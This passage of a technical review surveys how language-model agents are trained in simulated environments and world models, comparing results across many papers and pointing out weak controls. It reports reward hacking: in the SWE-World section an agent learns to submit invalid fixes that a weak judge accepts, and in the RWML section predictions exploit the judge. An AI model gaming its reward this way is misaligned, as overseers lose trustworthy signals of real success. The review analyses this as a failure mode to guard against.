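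The same model invents new tasks. It bases them on the existing tasks whose outcomes vary most, measured by the variance of the rewards $r_i$ over $n$ attempts:

$$\mathcal{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

With eight attempts, a task that the agent completes four times has a variance of 0.25, one that it completes once has a variance of 0.11, and one that it always fails has a variance of 0. The method therefore concentrates on tasks that are hard but possible for the current agent.

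The table averages the success rates of three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Real transitions used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
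| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Simulated training matched real training on WebShop, fell 5.5 points short on ALFWorld and nearly doubled the success rate on WebArena. The WebArena percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, so the gain is about nine tasks per agent. Chen and colleagues write that success on WebArena exceeded 30%, but no figure in their table is above 15%. A short period of real practice after simulated training gave the best results on WebShop and ALFWorld.

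The comparison also favours DreamGym because agents trained in the real environment didn't get the invented tasks. Without those tasks, DreamGym's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, while real training brought the same agent to 65.0%. Training in the simulator alone therefore seems to work less well than real training, and the invented tasks make up most of the difference. Removing the stored past transitions also lowered the success rate, from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena.

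### Equal numbers of real and simulated trajectories

Several studies have compared equal numbers of real and simulated trajectories, which separates the quality of the observations from the amount of data.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) trains software-repair agents in a partly simulated environment. An agent that fixes bugs normally works in a container, an isolated copy of a machine with everything the software needs, and many projects are hard to set up this way. SWE-World simulates only the steps that need the container. An ordinary file system handles reading and editing, so file contents are always correct. When the agent runs code, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits its fix, a second model predicts the test report and whether the fix passes.

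Sun and colleagues trained both models on records from real containers. They gave another model the true output and asked it for reasoning that leads to that output, then discarded reasoning that revealed the answer. Both models also receive the correct fix, which the agent never receives. The simulator therefore works only for bugs that somebody has already fixed, but it doesn't need to run the software, so the team could gather 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code repositories. The largest container-based dataset they list has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories.

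The same expert agent produced 5,700 trajectories in containers and 5,700 in the simulator. An agent fine-tuned on the container trajectories fixed 51.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent fine-tuned on the simulated trajectories fixed 52.2%, a difference of four bugs. Adding 3,600 container trajectories to the simulated ones raised the rate to 53.8%, but the test doesn't show whether the gain came from real observations or from more data.

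In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 successful episodes from the real environment or 1,000 from their simulator. A small agent trained by reinforcement learning collected both sets. They did not collect episodes with GPT-4o because the simulator had been trained on GPT-4o's trajectories and might have reproduced them. In ScienceWorld the two sets worked equally well, and 1,000 of each together worked better than either alone. The results in WebShop were similar, with the mixtures giving the most consistent gains. As in SWE-World, the larger mixture contains more data than either set alone, and there was no run with 2,000 real episodes for comparison.

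Li and colleagues trained each simulator on tens of thousands of real trajectories, far more than the 1,000 that the simulated episodes replaced, so this experiment doesn't show that simulation saves real data. A simulator would save data only if it were reused for many later agents or tasks.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, found a larger advantage for simulation. In their system, UI-Simulator, GPT-4o-mini summarises the page that an action should lead to, drafts its contents, then converts the draft into a structured page with a position for every element. Fixed rules handle simple actions such as scrolling. A teacher agent explores these pages without a task, and a model then writes an instruction that the teacher's actions would have fulfilled. An agent trained on these trajectories completed 6.3%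 of WebArena tasks. An agent trained on a similar number of trajectories, collected by running the same pipeline on the real test sites, completed 4.3%.

They attribute the difference to the limits of the real sites. A search for a product the store doesn't sell returns an empty page, which ruins the trajectory. Account pages need a login, and the few test accounts have similar settings. A simulator can fill every search and every account with content. The benefit comes from this wider coverage and doesn't depend on the invented pages matching real ones.

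These results are less surprising given how the agents are fine-tuned. In both Simia and SWE-World, the training loss covers the agent's reasoning and actions but not the observations, so the agent learns how to respond to the simulated text but not to reproduce it. A false observation therefore does harm mainly when it changes which action is right.

### How much grounding the simulator helps

UI-Simulator directly tests grounding by comparing two versions. One relies only on GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge. The other searches a small collection of real transitions from the test environment for the one closest to the current situation, then gives the real page to the simulator as an example.

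| Source of the agent's training data | WebArena (812 tasks) | AndroidWorld (116 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Simulator without real pages | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Simulator with retrieved real pages | 6.4% | 12.9% |

Retrieval added one completed task on WebArena and five on AndroidWorld, a set of everyday phone tasks. The real pages came from the apps used in the test, so the gain may also reflect early familiarity with those apps. Variety mattered more than retrieval. Wang, Yin and colleagues gave the teacher agent step-by-step goals. Without them, it kept choosing the same few elements, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 6.4% to 1.7% on WebArena and from 12.9% to 5.2% on AndroidWorld.

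In SWE-World, training the simulator on records from real containers also brought a small gain. Sun and colleagues had one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fix bugs while different models predicted the output of its code. The agent fixed 68.4% of the bugs with real containers, 60.2% with their trained 72-billion-parameter model, 59.4% with GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model without that training, and 55.2% with their trained 32-billion-parameter model. They did not test the 72-billion-parameter model before training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the container records. The agent's success rate was at least eight percentage points lower with a simulator than with real containers, but the trajectories that SWE-World produced were as good for training as real ones.

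The strongest evidence for grounding comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The Qwen Team started from a small pool of real trajectories in OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as email and scheduling. The team reduced each trajectory to a user request and an initial state, such as the installed apps and workspace files. It varied the states, reworded the requests and combined goals to make 4,000 simulated environments, each with a list of success conditions. The team then trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in these environments by reinforcement learning, with up to 50 turns per task.

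| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, no world-model training | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The world model was trained without OpenClaw data, so the gain shows that learning from one set of real environments can improve simulation of another. But Qwen3.6-Plus is a poor control because it scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, below the 54.7 of the model the Qwen Team built its simulator from. Some of the gain may therefore come from the better starting model. Running the same 4,000 environments with that starting model would show whether it does.

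### When the simulator also gives the reward

In supervised training, a failed episode that the simulator wrongly marks as a success adds one bad example. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns to trigger such mistakes, which is the model exploitation described earlier.

SWE-World trained two versions of the model that judges submitted fixes. One wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and was right 71.2% of the time, while the other gave no reasoning and was right 57.8% of the time. When an agent trained against the second version, its episodes became abruptly shorter after about 20 training steps because it had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the judge accepted. Against a judge that reasoned first, the reward rose steadily, and the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified went from 52.0% to 55.0%.

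When the model that predicts the output of code used reasoning, the success rate of an agent relying on it rose only from 55.2% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover from a slightly wrong error message by investigating further, whereas a wrong verdict counts a failure as a success. A developer with a limited budget for real execution might therefore do best to simulate the intermediate steps and actually run the final tests.

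They also used the judge to choose the best of eight attempts at each bug, which raised the success rate to 68.2%. But they describe the judge's input as including the correct fix and the tests, so this figure doesn't indicate how well the method would work on a new bug.

### Controlled simulation and the initial state

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also tests whether giving the simulator instructions on how to behave improves training. For tool servers, which give an agent access to files, databases and other services, the Qwen Team built prompts from real trajectories that had passed an automatic check. Each prompt describes the tools and the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions. In the controlled version, it also includes instructions to return occasional errors, split results over several pages, or fail part of a batch of operations.

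| Training of the 35B agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Both benchmarks run in real environments. Training in the uncontrolled simulator brought little or no benefit, which the Qwen Team attributes to the simulator lacking the information it needed to respond faithfully. The team concludes more broadly that the initial state is the bottleneck, because without a detailed enough description of it, the simulation becomes less accurate and the agent gains less.

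Li and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their simulators worked best when the input included the hidden contents or a real page of search results. But the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the initial state, because the control instructions introduce difficult conditions and give the simulator the final state that would count as success. The gain could come from harder practice, more information or both. A cleaner test would keep the instructions fixed and shorten the description of the initial state step by step.

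### Why invented worlds can help

For web search, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds instead of using real facts. Each is based on a database of 300 to 500 consistent rows. One contains a ranking of smartphones for 2029, with real brands but fictional models. In another, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. Database queries supply the correct answers, and a language model then writes questions to match them. When the agent searches, the world model writes search results and web pages that agree with the database.

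After training in these worlds, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score on WideSearch rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and a 397-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0. In WideSearch, agents fill in tables with information from the real web, and the score is the F1 over individual table cells.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives two reasons for preferring invented facts. First, the agent has to learn to search, because it can't recall answers that exist only in a fictional world. Second, a simulator that imitates a real search engine will sometimes produce false but plausible claims about real people and companies, and the agent may later treat them as true. Claims about an obviously fictional Mars colony carry less of this risk.

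The team also trained the same agent with a live search engine. They compared the two agents only over the first 60 training steps, during which the one trained in simulation reached 50.3 and the one trained on live search reached 45.6. Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task. The number of pages opened in full rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task for the simulation-trained agent and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the other. The simulator had instructions to hint at answers in its search results without giving them, so the agent had to open pages. Real results often contain enough to answer an easy question, which teaches an agent to stop at the results.

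The advantage over live search may therefore have little to do with simulation. Shortening the text of real search results could have the same effect on behaviour. Without that control, the experiment shows that agents can train well with a fictional search engine, but not that it is better than a real one.

Even so, the result weakens the claim that next states must be real. A search agent needs to learn when to reformulate a query, which result to open and how to combine partial answers. These skills depend on the content of the results but not on whether it is true. The simulated search tool must still respond as a real one does, which Qwen-AgentWorld learned from real records. The facts must also stay consistent within an episode, and the reward must reflect the correct answer, which the database guarantees.

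This distinction also explains an apparent conflict in the WebShop results. Simulated episodes did badly in the replay test, probably because of invented product codes, yet they trained an agent about as well as real ones. The agent has to learn to click on a code that appears in the results, and it can learn this from invented codes as well as from real ones. Invented rules are more dangerous. The prompted ALFWorld simulator accepted the verb "put", so an agent that practised in it would learn a command that the real game rejects. Invented facts, such as the options of a common shell command, are also harmful when an agent must later rely on them without looking them up.

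### Worlds written as programs

A simulator can also keep its facts consistent by storing them in a database and running code. *Agent World Model* (2026) does this for agents that call tools, with generated code that determines how each action changes the database and more code that checks whether the task is complete. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a whole personal computer with a system called WildAWM.

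A coding agent based on the open model GLM-5.2 invents a person with a job, contacts and continuing activities. It then plans that person's life one day at a time and writes a program that makes the matching changes to local files, eight services such as messaging, and copies of 15 websites. The pipeline keeps a day only if two separate runs of the program produce the same result. By the last day, each computer holds an average of about 170,000 database records and 50 files. In one task, a technician has to find the client's approval in an old chat, compare stock lists and a specification sheet, and put the right surge protector in a shopping cart. Two of the products have identical specifications, so the agent has to use their photos to choose between them.

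Language models also write the tasks, and each task must pass five checks before it enters the training set. Agents built from several models attempt each task six times, with a hint in half of the attempts.

- The program that marks the task must agree with two model judges on all six attempts.
- It must report failure when nobody has done anything.
- At least one attempt must succeed.
- The three attempts without a hint must not all succeed.
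- A judge must keep to its verdict when told that the opposite is true.

This process produced 341 tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solves about 60%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 100 GLM-5.2 trajectories from these worlds, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 208 other tasks. Across eight benchmarks not used in training, the 35-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 21.8 to 30.0. The larger model's score on WebArena rose from 53.5 to 67.3. With reinforcement learning alone, the larger model averaged only 48.1, so about half of its gain depended on first imitating a stronger model.

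The checks mattered a great deal. The team repeated the small model's fine-tuning with one check removed at a time and measured its average score across three outside benchmarks and the team's own test tasks. The model scored 22.3 before training and 31.9 after training with all five checks. Without the requirement that the judges agree, it scored 22.6, so training barely helped. As in SWE-World, errors in judging success did more damage than one might expect from errors in the simulated world itself.

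Observations in WildAWM are the exact output of real programs in a world that a language model made up, rather than recordings or predictions. The silent corruption that Liu and colleagues found in simulated databases can't happen in the same way, because a real database stores every change. But a program can also be wrong about how real software behaves, and it will then be wrong in every episode. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not train the same agents in real environments or with a language model as the simulator, so their results don't show how training in executable worlds compares with either.

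### Repeated training on generated data

Each of these experiments trains an agent once on simulated data, but developers may want to repeat the process, using the improved agent and its simulated episodes to train the next simulator. "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, shows how repeated training on generated data can go wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous copy's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the text then degenerated until, by the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

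The cause is partly sampling. Suppose an API returns a certain error once in every 100 calls, and a simulator has learned this rate exactly. If it generates 100 calls, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them contains the error, and a second simulator trained only on those calls would never produce it. After a second round of generation, the chance that the error has vanished is 53%. Agents also most need to practise on rare errors, many of which are missing from the original log.

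Keeping the original log in every round prevents this particular loss because the recorded error stays in the training data. Shumailov and colleagues found a much smaller decline when 10% of each round's training data was original. In "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new synthetic set replaces the last one. If all the real and synthetic data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level. Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern.

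Among the agent systems, DreamGym comes closest to such a loop, because its simulator retrieves its own earlier predictions as examples. Its store also contains real records, but Chen and colleagues did not test what happens as the synthetic share grows. In Simia, a stronger model writes the data for a weaker one, so errors don't pass back to their source. However, its 30,000 trajectories come from 76 samples and may leave out much of what a real office system does. WildAWM's programs can't lose the error messages written into their code, but a language model chose which ones to include. The mixtures in SWE-World and *From Word to World* performed well after one round, but one round is not enough to show whether they would prevent collapse.

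## Experiments in which the agent itself learns to predict

A simulator that trains on its own output can drift away from the environment it imitates. Developers can avoid this by training the agent, instead of a simulator, to predict recorded observations. One network then computes both the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ and the prediction $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, so an update that improves its predictions also changes how it acts.

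Every episode an agent plays already contains the environment's replies, which the agent can learn to predict. Most agent training leaves these replies out of the loss. The experiments below train on them too, either before the agent learns to act or at the same time.

### Trying other actions at an expert's states

Expert demonstrations rarely show what happens after a bad action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, collect these missing outcomes. At each state in an expert's trajectory, the agent proposes several actions of its own, and software runs each one in the real environment. While booking a flight, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message that appears in no demonstration. The agent then learns to predict these outcomes by minimising

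$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

Here $s_i$ is one of the $N$ expert states, $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th of $K$ alternative actions, and $s_i^j$ is the text the environment returned. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on these transitions and the expert's own. A second stage trains the same weights to reproduce the expert's actions. The method needs an environment that can return to the same state several times, which is easy for a text game but not for a live shop.

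Zhang and colleagues also used the outcomes for what they call self-reflection. The model compares the outcomes of the expert's action and its own alternative, and explains why the expert's was better, for instance because its own choice of shirt exceeded the budget. It then learns to write the explanation followed by the expert's action. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which are success rates except for SearchQA.

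| Benchmark | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| $\tau$-bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (F1) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Prediction followed by imitation beat imitation alone for all three models on all eight benchmarks, with the same number of training steps. Some of these gains are only a few tasks. The WebArena-Lite percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, which would make the gain there about six tasks. Self-reflection did better than prediction in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark and worse in nine, so it is also a good way to learn from real outcomes.

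Two other comparisons suggest that the outcomes matter. In one, the model learned from explanations of the expert's actions that were written without access to any outcomes. Its success rate fell from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop. In the other, the model learned to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, without seeing what the alternatives led to. This raised the rates to 82.8% and 53.1%, less than learning to predict outcomes did, and training collapsed soon afterwards.

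Prediction training also worked steadily better as the number of alternatives per state grew, but self-reflection worked best with two to four. The prediction result fits the evidence in earlier sections that coverage matters. On WebShop, prediction training with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation with all of them. The lead over imitation lasted through later reinforcement learning on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested this.

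*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* repeated the method with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and found much smaller gains. On the standard test games, adding prediction to imitation raised the score from 84.9% to 85.6%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a rise from 78.1% to 82.8%. On $\tau^2$-Bench, with Qwen3-8B, prediction made no difference (43.3% against 43.7%). The benefit of prediction may therefore depend on how well the imitation stage works on its own.

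### Rewarding predictions by meaning

The method that *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* proposes, RWML for short, uses no expert demonstrations. The agent plays each training task three times in ALFWorld or six times in $\tau^2$-Bench, and every step becomes a prediction exercise. The model reads the history and the action, reasons, and writes the observation it expects. The reward is the embedding score from the first section, where $E$ is the embedding model, $\hat o$ the predicted observation, $o$ the real one and $\tau_d$ a fixed threshold:

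$$d = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat o), E(o)\big), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model learns from this reward through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind most of the results in this section. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same input and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

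$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\Big]$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of that answer under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Clipping limits how far one update can move this ratio. Suppose two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two rewarded answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

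There is good reason to remove transitions that are too easy to predict. RWML fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on 10% of the data and has it predict each remaining transition ten times. If the copy is nearly always right, RWML keeps the transition in the training set with only 10% probability.

The table gives average success rates over three runs. The ALFWorld agent is Qwen2.5-7B and the $\tau^2$-Bench agent is Qwen3-8B.

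| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task rewards | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised prediction, then task rewards | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Imitation of an expert | 82.5% | 43.7% |

RWML more than doubled the ALFWorld success rate without any information about which episodes succeeded. A control that rewarded only the format of the answer gained far less, as the next section explains. As a first stage before training on task rewards, RWML added 6.9 points, and 10.9 in unfamiliar kinds of room. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the gain over task rewards alone was 5.7 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 100 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks, and scores varied by around two points between runs.

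Much of the improvement seems to come from learning which actions the environment will reject. After RWML, the share of actions on ALFWorld that were invalid or accomplished little, such as looking around again, fell from 59% to 39%, and the share of invalid tool calls on $\tau^2$-Bench fell from 25% to 9%. But Qwen2.5-7B gained little on $\tau^2$-Bench, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model gained much more, so a model may need a certain level of skill before it can use what it learns from predicting.

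### Invalid actions and lost skills

On average, 43.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid. Without the filter for easy transitions, these actions made up much of the training data, and the success rate after RWML was 2.9%, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model. This is probably because the reply to an invalid command is nearly always the same, so a model can earn reward by predicting that reply whatever the agent does. When the training data came from scripted episodes with no invalid actions, removing the filter did little harm. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, lost only 2.5 points without the filter on $\tau^2$-Bench.

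The choice of reward also mattered. When a language model's score replaced the embedding distance as the reward, the ALFWorld agent reached 14.5% with scores of only 0 or 1 and 3.6% with partial credit allowed. Some of the rewarded predictions had exploited the judge's weaknesses, as also happened with the Qwen Team's judge.

Supervised prediction also made the model forget more of its earlier training. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on the ALFWorld data.

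| Test | Before | After supervised prediction | After RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 77.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 32.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| MATH-500 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

Qwen3-8B lost less than 2.5 points on every test with either method. Consistent with this pattern, supervised prediction changed a much larger share of the weights than RWML did. Training with RWML and then on task rewards changed about the same share as training on task rewards alone.

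### Prediction as a warm-up

Li and colleagues tested supervised prediction as the first of three training stages. Their agent learned to predict observations from 1,000 trajectories, then learned to act by imitating another 1,000, and finally trained on task rewards. It ended with a higher success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than an agent that skipped the first stage. They suggest that the first stage corrects wrong assumptions about the environment. For example, an agent might expect "pick up" to work in ALFWorld. But the first stage also gave the agent more training, so a fairer baseline would have spent the same number of steps on extra imitation.

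*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a warm-up with no later stage at all. The Qwen Team took a 35-billion-parameter agent and trained it by reinforcement learning to predict single observations, using the judge-based reward described earlier. The exercises involved no tool calls and no extended interaction. The team then tested the model directly as an agent:

| Benchmark | Similar environment in the prediction training? | Before | After |
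|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | yes | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | yes | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | yes | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (F1 per cell) | yes | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | no | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | no | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (tool use) | no | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The WideSearch gain of 12.8 points is not far below the 16.3 the team got from training an agent inside fictional search worlds. The team's explanation is that the model learned to predict an action's result in its reasoning before acting. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to unknown recipients. Before the warm-up, the model wrongly expected the server to consult its routing table first and kept trying fixes there until time ran out. After the warm-up, it predicted that the server would check the recipient first and fixed the right setting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share of correct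 predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, counting only turns where the model made an explicit prediction in its reasoning.

The model improved about as much on the three benchmarks with no similar environment in training as on the others. It may have learned something general about how software responds, or it may have benefited from practice in careful reasoning over long inputs, which the judge's reward would also encourage. To distinguish these explanations, the team would need to give the same model an equal amount of reinforcement learning on a task with long inputs but no environments.

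### Learning to predict and act together

A warm-up adds a training stage. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, instead add prediction to the reward training itself. Their agents work in a computer terminal, where fewer than 15% of the attempts by one of their models solved the task. GRPO learns little from the rest, although each failed attempt records what the terminal returned. ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

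$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The GRPO term covers the agent's own tokens. In the other term, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all observation tokens and $\mathcal{O}'$ is the subset that came from the terminal. $\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. The model already computes the probabilities of all these tokens during GRPO, so the extra term needs no new episodes and almost no extra computation.

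The table shows results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeeded, and pass@5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once.

| Starting model | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, ECHO | Pass@5, GRPO | Pass@5, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitating an expert | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
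| Qwen3-14B | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 19.1% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO roughly doubled pass@1 for the two models that had not been trained on expert demonstrations. Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts, and Qwen3-14B from 23 to 48. The model trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained only one success. On 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, all three models improved by 5 to 10 percentage points. On these tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO and no demonstrations matched the expert-trained model with GRPO (63.7% against 63.5%), but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it closed only half the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which commands to try first, and that an agent can't learn this by predicting the terminal's output.

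They also measured how well each model predicted the terminal's replies to another agent, Qwen3-32B. On the held-out tasks, ECHO cut Qwen3-8B's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07, raising the typical probability it gave the correct token from about 75% to 93%. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, though it raised the success rate on those tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. An agent can evidently become much better at its tasks without predicting the environment's text much better. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem concerns the knowledge implicit in a very capable agent's choices.

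Values of the weight $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.05 worked, and the main experiments used 0.05. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use the same kind of sum but make the prediction term more selective. Their method, PaW, has three parts:

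- It trains on the 75% of transitions where the agent was least certain which action to take, since these are likely to be real decisions.
- It sets the weight separately for each group of attempts at a task, as $\lambda_g = \max(0,\, 1 - \bar R_g / R_{\max})$. Here $\bar R_g$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible, so prediction counts most where the agent is failing.
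- It replaces the usual loss $-\log p$ for each token with $1-p$, and ignores tokens that the model already gives a probability $p$ above 0.2.

The last change is meant to stop the model from memorising noise, such as random product codes. Suppose the model gives a code a probability of 0.01 and an ordinary word 0.15. The usual loss pushes on them with strengths of 0.99 and 0.85, so it pushes slightly harder on the code. The new loss pushes with strength $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for the code and 0.13 for the word. It also stops pushing once a token's probability reaches 0.2, so PaW is not designed to produce an accurate simulator.

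The table gives success rates. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to single steps.

| Model and reward training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

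The gains are smaller for the larger model, and in three of the four comparisons they are also smaller with GiGPO than with GRPO. On question answering with a search tool, PaW added only 0.9 to 3.0 points. It had its largest effect where reward training had failed. On WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B learned almost nothing from GRPO because nearly every attempt earned zero reward, and it finished at 4.0%. With PaW it reached 62.2%. The prediction term kept training the model while there were no rewards, until the model began to succeed and GRPO had differing rewards to compare.

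When Lu and colleagues put the usual loss back, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, worse than with GRPO alone. ECHO, however, used the same loss and improved its results. The weight on the loss may explain the difference. PaW's weight can be as high as 1, which is 20 times ECHO's and five times the value at which some ECHO runs collapsed. The result therefore shows that the usual loss is harmful at a high weight, but leaves open whether the new loss is better at a low one.

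### What an agent should predict

All of these methods train the agent on the text the environment prints. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text often omits what the agent needs for its next decision. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent heats a cup and the game prints only that the agent has heated the cup using the microwave. The message leaves out that the microwave didn't have to be open and that the cup is still in the agent's hand, so the agent can go straight to the cabinet.

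Their method, agent-authored world modelling, builds its targets from real transitions in four steps:

1. At every step of a successful trajectory, software runs the recorded action and three others from the same state. This produced 76,156 transitions for ALFWorld and 19,884 for WebShop.
2. The agent reads the situation and writes three things it believes about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
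3. A search through the other episodes finds three transitions relevant to each belief or question.
4. Qwen3-30B reads all of this and writes a short paragraph that corrects wrong beliefs, answers the questions where it can, and describes the rules that matter for the task. Its instructions forbid it to suggest actions.

The agent then learns to write that paragraph when it sees the situation. For a WebShop task that asked for pyjamas in a certain size and colour, the paragraph explained that search terms don't select a product's options, so the agent has to click on them. The ordinary prediction target, a summary of the next page, wrongly implied that the shop had already selected the size and colour.

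Cai and colleagues compared these targets with next-observation prediction as the first stage of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short imitation stage on 32 trajectories usually came next, followed by GRPO on task rewards.

| Environment and first stage | Short imitation only | Short imitation, then GRPO | GRPO without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, none | 12.0% | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| ALFWorld, next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% | 13.2% |
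| ALFWorld, agent-authored | 24.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop, none | 4.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| WebShop, next observation | 2.1% | 67.2% | 54.2% |
| WebShop, agent-authored | 10.7% | 73.4% | 63.8% |

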